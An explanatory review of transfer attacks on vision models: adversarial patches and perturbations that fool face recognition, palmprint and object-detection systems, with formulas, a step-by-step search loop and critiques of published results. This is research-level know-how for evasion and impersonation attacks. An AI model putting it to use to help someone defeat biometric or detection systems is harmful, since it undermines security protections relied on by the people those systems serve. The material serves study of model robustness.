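# Local optima, starting points and budget size in the search for transferable adversarial perturbations

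## What is being optimised, and how is transfer measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns images. A neural network that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after the brightness of its pixels shifts by a few steps, too few for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classes such attacks as evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because the attacker changes only the inputs to a trained model and not its training.

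An adversarial patch changes only one region of the picture, such as a square in a photograph or the outline of an eyeglass frame on a face. The change may be plainly visible.

Finding such a change usually takes a gradient, which tells us how fast the model's error grows as each pixel gets brighter. Computing it requires the model's weights. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the system fully, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it. Someone without the weights can still run the search on another model that does the same job, called the surrogate model, and hope that the result carries over. An unseen model is one that was not used in the search, and transfer is the perturbation's success on such a model. Papers also call the surrogate the source or substitute model, and the unseen model the target, victim or black-box model. "Target" is ambiguous,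 because many attacks also aim at a target label or a target person.

In the strict version of the setting, described in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker does not query the unseen model while computing the perturbation. NIST's black-box category is looser because it allows an attacker to submit inputs and read the outputs.

### The problem on paper

The search needs a number to push up. For a classifier this is normally the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $g$ for the surrogate. An attack that may change the whole image then solves

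$$\max_{x'} \; L(g(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where the double bars stand for the largest change to any one pixel. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use this form in a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks. The unseen model appears nowhere in it. Whatever transfer comes out is a by-product of raising the loss on a different network.

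This attack is untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one chosen label, so it lowers the loss computed for that label.

For a patch, a binary mask $M$ replaces the limit on every pixel. The mask has the size of the image, with 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, write the problem as

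$$\max_{x} \; L_g(x, x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \odot (1-M) = x_s \odot (1-M).$$

Here $x_s$ is the attacker's own photograph, $x_t$ is a second photograph for comparison, $L_g$ is the attack objective on the surrogate, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where $M$ is 0, the constraint becomes $x = x_s$, so the pixel cannot change. Where $M$ is 1, it becomes $0 = 0$, so the pixel can change.

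Xiao and colleagues compute a separate patch for each pair of photographs, whereas other patches have to work on any picture. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) optimised each patch over 20 training images and three surrogates at once, randomly rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees and shifting it by up to 68 pixels during the search. They minimised the average loss for the chosen label, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

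### Faces

A face recognition model has to cope with people who were absent from its training data, so it cannot rely on a fixed list of labels. It turns each image into a list of numbers, an embedding, scaled to length one. The model treats two photographs as similar if their embeddings lie close together:

$$D(x_s, x_t) = \| f(x_s) - f(x_t) \|_2^2.$$

For unit vectors, this equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. It ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 4 when they point in opposite directions.

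Face verification checks whether two photographs show the same person by comparing their similarity with a threshold. Face identification compares one photograph with a gallery of known people and returns the closest match.

An attacker may want to avoid being recognised (dodging) or to be taken for a chosen person (impersonation). The dodging objective, $L_g = D$, pushes the embedding away from the other photograph of the same person. The impersonation objective, $L_g = -D$, pulls it towards the chosen person's photograph. Under verification an impersonator only has to get past the threshold, whereas under identification the chosen person must also be closer than everyone else in the gallery. Xiao and colleagues report lower impersonation rates under identification, so a rate for one task is a poor guide to the rate for the other.

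### One iteration of the search

The standard search starts from a point $p_0$ and repeats a short loop, often hundreds of times. The current patch is $p_n$. In Xiao and colleagues' version, one pass goes as follows.

1. Paste the patch into the photograph: $x_n = x_s \odot (1-M) + p_n \odot M$.
2. Draw a random image transformation $T$ and apply it to $x_n$.
3. Feed $T(x_n)$ to the surrogate, compute the objective, and work back to its gradient $\nabla$ with respect to the patch pixels.
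4. Smooth the gradient with a Gaussian kernel $W$, so that each pixel's value becomes a weighted average over its neighbourhood: $W * \nabla$.
5. Add momentum: $m_{n+1} = \mu\, m_n + (W * \nabla) / \|W * \nabla\|_1$, starting from $m_0 = 0$.
6. Move every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign: $p_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_{n+1})$.
7. Clip each pixel back into the interval from $p_0 - \epsilon$ to $p_0 + \epsilon$.

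The random transformation comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. With probability one half, they enlarged the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels and padded it with zeros to 330; otherwise they left it unchanged. This is meant to stop the search from relying on one exact alignment of pixels, much as random crops do in ordinary training. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing can reduce transfer when the surrogate is a robust model.

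Smoothing serves a similar purpose with less computation. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) wanted a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of an image. Shifts of up to 10 pixels each way produce 441 copies, each of which needs its own gradient. They showed that if the network responds almost identically to slightly shifted copies, convolving one gradient with a kernel of weights gives approximately the same result as using all 441.

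Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, so one unusual gradient changes the search direction less. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, divide each new gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it, because the size of the raw gradients varies a lot between iterations. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Xiao and colleagues use $\mu = 1$, which keeps every past gradient in the total at full weight.

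Step 6 uses only the sign of the total, so a pixel with a large effect on the objective moves by the same amount, $\alpha$, as a pixel with hardly any effect.

In step 6 of their algorithm, Xiao and colleagues subtract the update step, although they state the problem as a maximisation. Taken literally, this would move an impersonation patch away from the person it should resemble. The usual rule is to add the step to increase the objective and subtract it to decrease the objective. The 2017 momentum paper adds it when raising the loss on the correct label and subtracts it when lowering the loss on a target label, and *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) adds it for a maximisation. The patches of Xiao and colleagues succeed on their surrogates nearly every time, so the minus sign is most likely a slip in the printed algorithm or a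 leftover from a version that minimised a loss.

In a worked example of the loop, a single pixel starts at 120, with a budget of 10, a step size of 6 and a decay factor of 1. Clipping keeps it between 110 and 130. In this example, the smoothed and normalised gradient is +0.3 in the first iteration. (Real values are far smaller, since their absolute values over the whole image add up to 1.) The running total is 0.3, which is positive, so the pixel moves to 126. In the second iteration the gradient is −0.1. The total is now 0.2, still positive, so the pixel moves to 132 and is clipped to 130. Without momentum, the second step would have followed the −0.1 and returned the pixel to 120. With the minus sign and the same two gradients, the pixel would have moved to 114 and then 108, and clipping would have returned it to the lower limit of 110.

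### Two kinds of budget

The budget limits either how much each pixel can change or how much of the image the perturbation can cover. Epsilon is the largest change allowed to any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and is usually 16 for perturbations of the whole image. Wang and colleagues use this value with ten iterations and a step of 1.6, so a pixel that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit exactly. Pintor and colleagues set no epsilon but limit the patch to 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 5% of its area.

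Together the two limits define the search space, the set of all perturbations that the search may return. This space can be pictured as a box, where area sets the number of dimensions and epsilon sets the length of the sides. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels in three colours, for example, has 7,500 dimensions. Xiao and colleagues use both limits, with a mask for the region and an epsilon of 40 for impersonation. For dodging they set epsilon to 255, which imposes no limit because no pixel value can change by more than that.

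Step 7 of the printed algorithm centres the box on the starting image, whereas the paper's text measures epsilon from the attacker's photograph. The two agree if the search starts from that photograph, but if it starts from another image, the printed clip moves the box to that image. This matters for any comparison of starting points.

### Peaks, sharp and flat

For a fixed surrogate, the objective has a value at every point in the box, and the search looks for higher values. A local optimum is a point that no small permitted change improves, although a better point exists elsewhere in the box. The pixel stuck at 130 may still have a gradient pointing upwards, but the budget does not allow that change. The global optimum is the best point in the whole box. A box with 7,500 dimensions cannot be searched exhaustively, so in practice the evidence that a search ended at a local optimum is that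 a restart, which repeats the same search from another starting point, reaches a higher value.

Optima also differ in shape. Around a sharp one the loss changes quickly, and around a flat one slowly. Suppose one peak has a loss of 9 that drops to 2 after a tiny nudge in the worst direction, and another has a loss of 7 that drops only to 6. The ordinary search prefers the 9. A method called reverse adversarial perturbation, which Wang and colleagues include in their review, prefers the second peak because it scores each point by the worst value nearby:

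$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L(g(x' + n), y).$$

Some authors flip the sign of the objective, which turns maxima into minima, and look for flat minima, as in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025).

All of these terms describe the surrogate's landscape, and an unseen model has its own. The surrogate's global optimum may score only moderately on the unseen model, or very poorly. A search overfits the surrogate when it raises the objective through features that other models do not share. A patch may therefore transfer badly because the search stopped at too low an objective value on the surrogate, or because it reached a high value by overfitting.

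### Counting successes

The success rate is the share of adversarial images that produce the result the attacker wanted. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds if it gives the label the attacker chose. Dodging succeeds if the model no longer recognises the attacker, and impersonation succeeds if it accepts the attacker as the chosen person. The rate is called white-box success when measured on the surrogate and transfer when measured on an unseen model.

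Attacks can succeed far more often on the surrogate than on other models. Wang and colleagues ran the loop without transformations, smoothing or momentum on 1,000 whole images with a budget of 16. The resulting images fooled the surrogate, a ResNet-50, 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time.

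These figures depend on which images are counted. If an unseen model already misclassifies 20% of clean images, a perturbation that does nothing would score 20%. Xie and colleagues avoided this by testing only on images that every network in the experiment classified correctly beforehand. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) filtered its images in the same way, but still warns that the common untargeted test with a budget of 16 can overestimate genuine transfer, because the choice of surrogate alone can produce high rates under such permissive conditions.

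A targeted rate, the share of images that receive the chosen label, can also understate a patch's effect. Pintor and colleagues therefore report it alongside each model's accuracy on clean images and its accuracy with the patch in place. On unseen models with adversarial training (training on perturbed images, as a defence), the patches lowered accuracy about as much as on ordinary unseen models but almost never produced the chosen label.

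## Why can a patch that defeats one model fail on another?

The search uses only the surrogate, but other models can respond differently to the same patch, as the gap between white-box success and transfer in Wang and colleagues' tests shows.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, gave this gap a formal definition. They wrote it for perturbations of whole images, but it works equally well for patches. Imagine a large population of trained models, of which the attacker holds $N$ as surrogates, $g_1$ to $g_N$. For a patch $p$, let $g(p)$ be a model's output on the picture with the patch in it. There are then two losses:

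$$L_E(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(g_i(p), y), \qquad L_P(p) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,[L(g(p), y)].$$

Transfer depends on $L_P$, the average over the whole population, but the attacker can compute only $L_E$, the average over the surrogates. Let $p^*$ be the patch with the highest $L_P$ that the budget allows. Yao and colleagues call $L_P(p^*) - L_P(p)$ the transferability error of $p$. It is zero when no permitted patch transfers better than $p$.

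Adding and subtracting the surrogate losses splits this error into three parts:

$$\underbrace{L_P(p^*) - L_E(p^*)}_{\text{underrating of } p^*} \;+\; \underbrace{L_E(p^*) - L_E(p)}_{\text{search shortfall}} \;+\; \underbrace{L_E(p) - L_P(p)}_{\text{overrating of } p}$$

The search shortfall is positive if $p^*$ scores higher than $p$ on the surrogates, meaning the search missed a better point. The overrating is positive if $p$ does better on the surrogates than on models in general. Overfitting causes this, but so does a surrogate that is easy to fool.

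Yao and colleagues prove that the transferability error is at most twice the largest difference between $L_E$ and $L_P$ at any point. They take $p$ to be the surrogates' global optimum, so the search shortfall cannot be positive. A real search may stop at a poor local optimum, and then the bound can fail even when the surrogates match the population perfectly.

### Pixels as weights

Ordinary training has the same structure. Researchers adjust a network's weights to lower the loss on a set of training images, then test the network on new images. Success on the new images is called generalisation. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) spelled out the correspondence in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, and credited Dong and colleagues with comparing transfer to generalisation.

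| | Training a network | Making a patch |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimiser changes | the weights | the pixels of the patch |
| What it works from | training images | the surrogate |
| What the result must handle | new images | unseen models |
| Sign of overfitting | good on training images, poor on new ones | high white-box success, low transfer |

A patch that has to work on many pictures can overfit its training pictures as well as its surrogate.

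Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, extended the analogy with a bound from learning theory. For a trained network, the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\log c / N}$, where $N$ is the amount of training data and $c$ measures how complex the network can be, so quadrupling the data roughly halves the gap. For a patch, $N$ counts the images and models used in the search, and $c$ measures how complex the patch can be.

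In their own experiments, they trained a patch with 270,000 adjustable values (300 by 300 pixels in three colours) on 614 images and only one surrogate model at a time. More images would help the patch work on new images, but the sample of models would still contain only one.

The bound also assumes independent samples from the population that supplies the test cases. Models trained on the same photographs are not independent, and researchers choose their unseen models by hand, so the analogy is more useful for suggesting methods than for guaranteeing transfer. Huang and colleagues used it to design self-ensemble methods, which vary the images, the surrogate and the patch during the search. Random changes to the training images made the patch weaker on its surrogate but stronger, on average, on seven unseen models, which suggests that the patch overfits the surrogate without those changes.

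A network can also do badly on new images because it never fitted its training images, which is called underfitting. Similarly, a patch can fail on other models because it is weak even on its own surrogate. Lin and colleagues try to address both underfitting and overfitting, using a better optimiser to escape "poor local maxima" and running the surrogate on several rescaled copies of the image to avoid overfitting.

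### An illustration with two peaks

The following example is invented. It shrinks the patch to a single number $d$, so that the whole landscape is visible at once. The surrogate's score is

$$S(d) = 3e^{-(d-2)^2} + 5e^{-(d-6)^2},$$

and the unseen model's score has only the first term, $U(d) = 3e^{-(d-2)^2}$. The surrogate has a peak of height 3 at $d = 2$ and a peak of height 5 at $d = 6$. Only the lower one exists on the unseen model.

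A search that starts at $d = 0$, where the slope is about 0.22, moves right and stops near 2. Both models score about 3 there. A search that starts at $d = 5$, where the slope is about 3.7, also moves right but stops near 6, where the surrogate scores 5 and the unseen model scores less than a millionth. With small steps, any search that starts below about 3.9 ends on the peak that the models share, and any that starts above it ends on the peak that only the surrogate has.

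The point that scores highest on the surrogate therefore transfers worst, and the local optimum at 2 transfers as well as any point can. An attacker who ran both searches and kept the point with the higher surrogate score would discard the one that transfers.

If the unseen model stands for the whole population, the error of the search that ended at 6 splits into three parts. The surrogate's rating of the point at 2 is correct, so the underrating is 0. The search shortfall is $3 - 5 = -2$, because the search reached a higher value on the surrogate than the most transferable point would have. The overrating is 5. The total error is 3, which is the most any point could have achieved on the unseen model. If the unseen model is instead identical to the surrogate and the search stops at 2, the error is 2, all of it search shortfall.

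The example shows only that such a reversal is possible. If the unseen model had the second term instead of the first, the higher peak would transfer and stopping at 2 would fail badly. We can't tell the two cases apart from the surrogate's landscape alone.

It also shows why transfer may work in only one direction. A search on the one-peaked model ends at 2, which scores 3 on the two-peaked model, but a search on the two-peaked model may end at 6, which scores nothing on the one-peaked model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports this kind of asymmetry between real networks, where easy transfer from model A to model B does not imply easy transfer from B to A.

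### Strong on the surrogate, weak elsewhere

The clearest real counterpart of the peak at 6 comes from aerial photographs. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in a picture and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) made patches that fill the background around an aircraft, using each of 20 detectors in turn as the surrogate, and tested the patches on all 20. They photographed 18 model aircraft and averaged the confidence, ignoring detections below 0.2.

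The patch made on YOLOv2, an early member of the widely used YOLO family of detectors, reduced YOLOv2's average confidence to 0.000. It had little effect on the successor, YOLOv3, whose average was 0.879 with the patch and 0.897 without it, or on four versions of YOLOv5. Yet the same patch lowered the average from 0.875 to 0.000 on a detector called RepPoints, and from 0.988 to 0.206 on another called RetinaNet. The solution found on YOLOv2 therefore worked on some detectors outside the YOLO family but failed on most of those within it.

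Lian and colleagues suggest that a poor detector provides enough information to make a patch that defeats it, but too little to make one that defeats a stronger model. They did not test this possible explanation experimentally.

There are two reasons to doubt this explanation, the first of which comes from their own results. Before the photographs, they had pasted the patches into images by software, beside the aircraft rather than around them. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms into one number, set at 1 for the unpatched images, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The patches made on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 did about equally well against an unseen detector, Faster R-CNN, with scores of 0.396 and 0.380. In the photographs, the corresponding confidences were 0.677 and 0.063. If YOLOv2 were simply too limited a model to produce a transferable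 patch, its patch should have done clearly worse in both tests. Printing, photographing or placement may have made the difference.

The other reason is that YOLOv2 did well as a surrogate in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which hid people instead of aircraft. They made patches on each of eight detectors and tested them on the other seven, again scoring results relative to the unpatched result, here set to 100. With an ordinary patch attack, patches from YOLOv2 lowered the unseen detectors' average score to 36.46. Only two of the eight surrogates did better, and patches from YOLOv3 lowered the average score only to 57.19. With Huang and colleagues' own method, YOLOv2 was the best surrogate, at 9.16. The task and the patches differ too much for this to overturn Lian and colleagues' observation, but it is evidence against a general rule that weak detectors make poor surrogates.

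### Six surrogates and a seventh model

Palmprint recognition identifies people by the lines and ridges of the palm. In *CAAP*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked seven palmprint models, four of them general-purpose image networks and three (CompNet, CCNet and CO3Net) designed for palms. In their strictest test, they made a single reusable patch on six of the models together and tried it on the seventh. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent, over images that the seventh model had classified correctly without the patch.

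| Model left out | Plain gradient patch | CAAP, square | CAAP, cross-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 22.17 | 91.03 | 92.97 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 30.17 | 96.15 | 96.53 |
| ResNet-18 | 73.52 | 83.47 | 85.30 |
| VGG-16 | 87.05 | 99.18 | 89.50 |
| CompNet | 12.22 | 60.98 | 98.71 |
| CCNet | 0.17 | 7.95 | 79.25 |
| CO3Net | 13.61 | 72.49 | 96.70 |

The plain gradient patch fooled CompNet 12.22% of the time and CCNet 0.17%, while the cross-shaped CAAP patch fooled them 98.71% and 79.25% of the time. Far better patches therefore existed, at least for an attacker free to choose the shape, but a plain search did not find one even with six surrogates. The same kind of plain gradient patch fooled VGG-16 87.05% of the time.

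Liu and colleagues describe their cross-shaped patch as less prone to overfitting the source model, and link the plain patch's weakness to its dependence on source-specific gradients. They infer this from the transfer rates and did not test it separately. The methods also differ in several other ways. CAAP trains a small network to shift, rotate and resize the patch for each image, simulates camera noise during the search, and uses features from a network trained on palmprints, an additional model that the plain search does not use.

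The paper compared a square patch with a cross of nearly the same area (729 and about 700 pixels, respectively). The cross reaches 40 pixels across the palm, and the square only 27. With the rest of the method unchanged, switching from the square to the cross raised the success rate on CCNet from 7.95% to 79.25%, but lowered it on VGG-16 by almost ten percentage points. The paper argues that a cross interrupts more of the long lines on which palmprint models rely. This is plausible and fits the results for the three palm-specific models, but the experiment measured only success rates, not which lines the models used.

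### Patches that are weak on their own surrogate

The 0.17% rate for CCNet may also reflect how hard CCNet is to attack. When Liu and colleagues made plain gradient patches directly on CCNet, with full access to its weights, the patches succeeded on 80.84% of images in one dataset, 19.79% in another and 8.79% in a third. The table of left-out models doesn't name a dataset, but if its figures come from the third, a rate of 0.17% is much less surprising, because the plain search rarely beat CCNet there even when CCNet was the surrogate. A low transfer rate only points to overfitting if the patch worked well on its surrogate.

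The largest comparison of patches on fast object detectors had a similar result. In *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection* (2024), Bayer, Münch and colleagues made ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tested all 280 on every detector. Each patch began as random noise, and the search ran for 100 passes through a set of photographs of people. They then pasted the patches onto people in two sets of test photographs and measured how far each detector's mean average precision fell.

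Patches from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best. Patches from YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR (the only detector outside the YOLO family) and the two small YOLOv8 models transferred poorly.

Patches optimized on almost every other group of detectors damaged YOLO-NAS more than patches optimized on YOLO-NAS itself. The exceptions were patches from RT-DETR and the two small YOLOv8 models. All 280 patches had the same size, range of pixel values and placement, so the search on YOLO-NAS could have found the better patches but did not. This looks much more like search shortfall than overfitting, because an overfitted patch should at least do well on its own surrogate.

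That conclusion needs care because the search lowered the detector's highest detection score on the training photographs, while the comparison used mean average precision on other photographs. A patch can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The result also does not show that a local optimum was the cause. One unlucky start cannot explain it, since the ten patches for each detector came from ten different random starts. Uninformative gradients, or a learning rate that suited the other detectors better, would produce the same pattern.

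Bayer and colleagues compared the colours of the patches from one of the weak YOLOv8 models with those of all 280 patches. They found similar distributions of red, green and blue, with some differences in hue and saturation. They did not test whether these differences, or anything else, caused the patches to fail.

### Which models share their weaknesses?

Bayer and colleagues found that a larger network usually produced better patches than a smaller one from the same group. But the 2018 study of asymmetric transfer found that, for image classifiers, adversarial examples from large models transferred less well than those from small ones, provided both models were accurate. The two studies used different tasks and attacks, and neither isolated size from everything else that changes with it, so choosing a larger surrogate is not a safe general rule.

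Later work suggests that the pairing of surrogate and unseen model matters more than the surrogate alone. *IAP* (2025) tested hard-to-see patches on six unseen classifiers and reports that transfer depended on how similar the two architectures were and on their relative sizes. The unseen model's robustness also plays a part. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), patches built from coloured polygons lowered the average precision of a range of YOLO detectors by a mean of about 0.37, relative to non-adversarial patterns. The drop was only 0.18 for YOLOv9e, a large model, which agrees with Bayer and colleagues' finding that large YOLOv9 models resist patches made for other detectors. But the second most robust detector was YOLOv12n, the smallest in its series, with a drop of 0.27.

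The broadest evidence on model similarity comes from perturbations rather than patches. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) takes 60 models that distinguish real from generated images and measures transfer across all 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and unseen model. Perturbations transferred better when the two models shared a backbone (the main network that extracts features) and when they shared training or pretraining data. This association across many existing models is stronger evidence than an explanation offered after a single surprising result, but weaker than an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

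The most important cause depended on the attack. It was the exact backbone for one attack and the shared training and pretraining data for another. Patches can therefore transfer well between two models with one search method and poorly with another, because each method finds different points on the surrogate's loss landscape.

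## How much does the starting point change transfer?

The same search method can also end at different points on the same landscape, depending on where it starts. Xiao and colleagues tested this for patches by replacing the starting image in their algorithm and keeping the other printed steps the same. Impersonation success on unseen open models rose in every comparison. But the new starting image was a photograph of the person the attacker wanted to imitate, so it already contained features that other models respond to. Starting images without such content, like random noise or plain grey, seem to matter much less, although the evidence comes mostly from tests on the surrogate alone.

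### Starting from the attacker's face or the chosen person's

Xiao and colleagues used three face recognition models with public weights: ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet. Each served in turn as the surrogate, with the other two as unseen models. The photographs came from two datasets, LFW (faces in uncontrolled conditions) and CelebA-HQ (high-quality images of faces). For impersonation, they chose 400 pairs of photographs of different people from each dataset. The patch had the shape of an eyeglass frame, and the search took 400 steps of size 1 with an epsilon of 40. For each model, they set the verification threshold that gave the highest accuracy on 6,000 LFW pairs.

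The two searches are called TAP-TIDIM and TAP-TIDIMv2. TAP-TIDIM is the loop described earlier, with random resizing, smoothing and momentum, and it starts from the attacker's photograph. TAP-TIDIMv2 starts from the chosen person's photograph. The comparison covers only impersonation, because a dodging attack has no chosen person to start from.

With ArcFace as the surrogate on CelebA-HQ, the new start raised success on CosFace from 36.75% to 49.75% (147 to 199 of the 400 pairs) and on FaceNet from 27.25% to 34.25%. Both searches fooled ArcFace itself every time, so an attacker could not have told them apart by white-box success alone.

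The table gives the percentage impersonation rates on CelebA-HQ for all six combinations of surrogate and unseen model. The pasting column is for a simpler attack that involves no search.

| Surrogate | Unseen model | Pasting only | Search from attacker's face | Search from chosen person's face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | CosFace | 37.00 | 36.75 | 49.75 |
| ArcFace | FaceNet | 30.00 | 27.25 | 34.25 |
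| CosFace | ArcFace | 47.25 | 45.50 | 52.50 |
| CosFace | FaceNet | 30.00 | 37.25 | 41.75 |
| FaceNet | ArcFace | 47.25 | 18.00 | 30.00 |
| FaceNet | CosFace | 37.00 | 22.00 | 33.00 |

Starting the search from the chosen person's face worked better than starting from the attacker's face in every row. It also worked better on LFW, with a patch shaped like a respirator, and under identification instead of verification. Across these 48 comparisons on unseen open models, the gains ranged from 1 to 18 percentage points. The comparisons are not independent, since the same three models and two datasets recur throughout, but such a consistent direction is hard to attribute to luck.

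A rough check of the size of the gaps supports this. If we treat the two searches as independent samples of 400 pairs, the 13-point gap on CosFace is almost four standard errors (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), and the 7-point gap on FaceNet is about two. This check covers only the choice of photographs. The paper gives one rate per setting and no repeated runs, so we can't tell from it how much the random resizing alone would change the result.

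Changing the start also improved transfer more here than adding resizing and smoothing, two of the standard techniques. A version of the search with momentum but neither technique reached 31.00% on CosFace and 23.25% on FaceNet. Adding both gained 5.75 and 4.00 points, compared with 13.00 and 7.00 points for changing the start.

### How much of the gain was there before the search began?

The PASTE attack from Xiao and colleagues copies the eyeglass-shaped region of the chosen person's photograph onto the attacker's face. It makes no further changes and uses no gradients or surrogate model. CosFace accepted 37.00% of the pasted faces as the chosen person, and FaceNet accepted 30.00%.

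Optimising on ArcFace for 400 steps, starting from the attacker's face, did no better than copying the region around the chosen person's eyes. The likely reason is that this region differs between people in ways that all three models have learned to use, so copying it gives each model some real evidence of the chosen person's identity.

PASTE is also the starting point of TAP-TIDIMv2. Before the first step, its patch is the pasted image, with the chosen person's pixels inside the mask and the attacker's pixels everywhere else. With ArcFace as the surrogate, the search added 12.75 points on CosFace and 4.25 on FaceNet. TAP-TIDIM starts from an unaltered photograph of the attacker, which an accurate model should rarely accept as someone else, so nearly all of its 36.75% on CosFace must have come from the search. The search added more for TAP-TIDIM than for TAP-TIDIMv2, but TAP-TIDIM still finished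 with the lower score.

Two explanations fit the 13-point change equally well. The more modest one is that a search keeps part of the transferable content it starts with, and the chosen person's face has a lot of it. The other is that the search is fragile, and any new start could have moved the result by that much.

With FaceNet as the surrogate, the search made the pasted image transfer less well to both unseen models. After 400 steps, the success rate had fallen from 47.25% to 30.00% on ArcFace and from 37.00% to 33.00% on CosFace, while it had risen from 30.00% to 97.75% on FaceNet itself. On LFW, the drop on ArcFace was larger, from 41.50% to 16.50%.

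FaceNet's gradients apparently led the search to overwrite features that ArcFace relied on. A good starting point therefore does not protect against a surrogate whose gradients are wrong for the target model. Without the pasted-image column as a baseline, TAP-TIDIMv2 would look successful in the last two rows of the table, where it beat TAP-TIDIM by 12 and 11 points.

### Did both searches have the same space to explore?

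The algorithm as printed clips around the starting image, so changing the start also changes which patches the search can return.

If a pixel has a value of 60 in the attacker's photograph and 150 in the chosen person's, TAP-TIDIM can give it any value from 20 to 100, and TAP-TIDIMv2 any value from 110 to 190. These ranges don't overlap. If the photographs differ by more than 80 at even one pixel inside the eyeglass frame, the two searches cannot return the same patch. TAP-TIDIM may have missed the better patches simply because its budget ruled them out.

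The paper's text measures epsilon from the attacker's photograph. Under that rule, both searches would share one space, and the first clip would pull the pixel in the example from 150 back to 100. But the experiments seem to have followed the printed algorithm instead. Xiao and colleagues concede in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the solution of TAP-TIDIMv2 lies in the search space of TAP-TIDIM at an epsilon of 255, whereas the results in their table are for an epsilon of 40.

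They reply that the extra room does not help. At 255, the search from the attacker's face is allowed to return any patch, including every patch available to TAP-TIDIMv2, and 400 steps of size 1 are enough to move a pixel from any value to any other. Yet this search transferred worse at 255 than at 40, so they conclude that their point holds.

The reply answers the objection that the better patches were out of bounds, but it does not show that the starting point made the difference, because TAP-TIDIMv2 had two advantages. It began at the chosen person's face, and the limit of 40 kept it close to that face. An epsilon of 255 does not keep a search near any face. The reply also rests on a smaller test, which used 200 LFW pairs and ArcFace as the only surrogate.

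A cleaner experiment would fix the permitted range around the chosen person's photograph and vary only the starting point within it, for instance by choosing it at random. If those searches transferred as well as TAP-TIDIMv2, the gain would be due to the range, and if they transferred worse, it would be due to the start. The paper contains no such comparison, so its 13-point gain measures the combined effect of a new start and a new search space.

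On the harder identification task, with a gallery of 400 people, white-box success stays below 100%. TAP-TIDIMv2 also did better on the surrogate itself, by 1.5 to 7.25 points, in all 12 combinations of surrogate, dataset and patch shape. With ArcFace as the surrogate and the eyeglass frame on CelebA-HQ, for example, white-box success rose from 90.50% to 93.75%, while success on CosFace rose from 12.00% to 25.75%.

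The identical scores of 100% under verification therefore do not show the difference, because the rate is the same whether a patch passes the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin. TAP-TIDIM seems to have ended at a somewhat worse point even when measured on the surrogate, though a local optimum is only one possible reason.

### A random first step

Noise is the usual alternative to a photograph as a starting point. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tried a random start for perturbations of whole images. It improved white-box success but reduced transfer.

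The first experiment used a single-step attack. It computes one gradient at the original image and changes every pixel by the full budget, 16 on a scale of 256, to push the surrogate towards the label it considers least likely. The randomised version first changes every pixel by 8, up or down at random, then computes the gradient at this new point and uses the remaining 8 for the gradient step.

The test used 10,000 images and five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2, plus adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2. The table gives error rates in per cent, with the rates on the four other models averaged.

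| Surrogate | Surrogate, plain step | Surrogate, random start | Other four, plain step | Other four, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2 | 70.5 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 35.8 | 32.5 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6 | 64.8 | 31.0 | 24.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 36.1 | 32.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4 | 37.5 | 33.5 | 27.7 |

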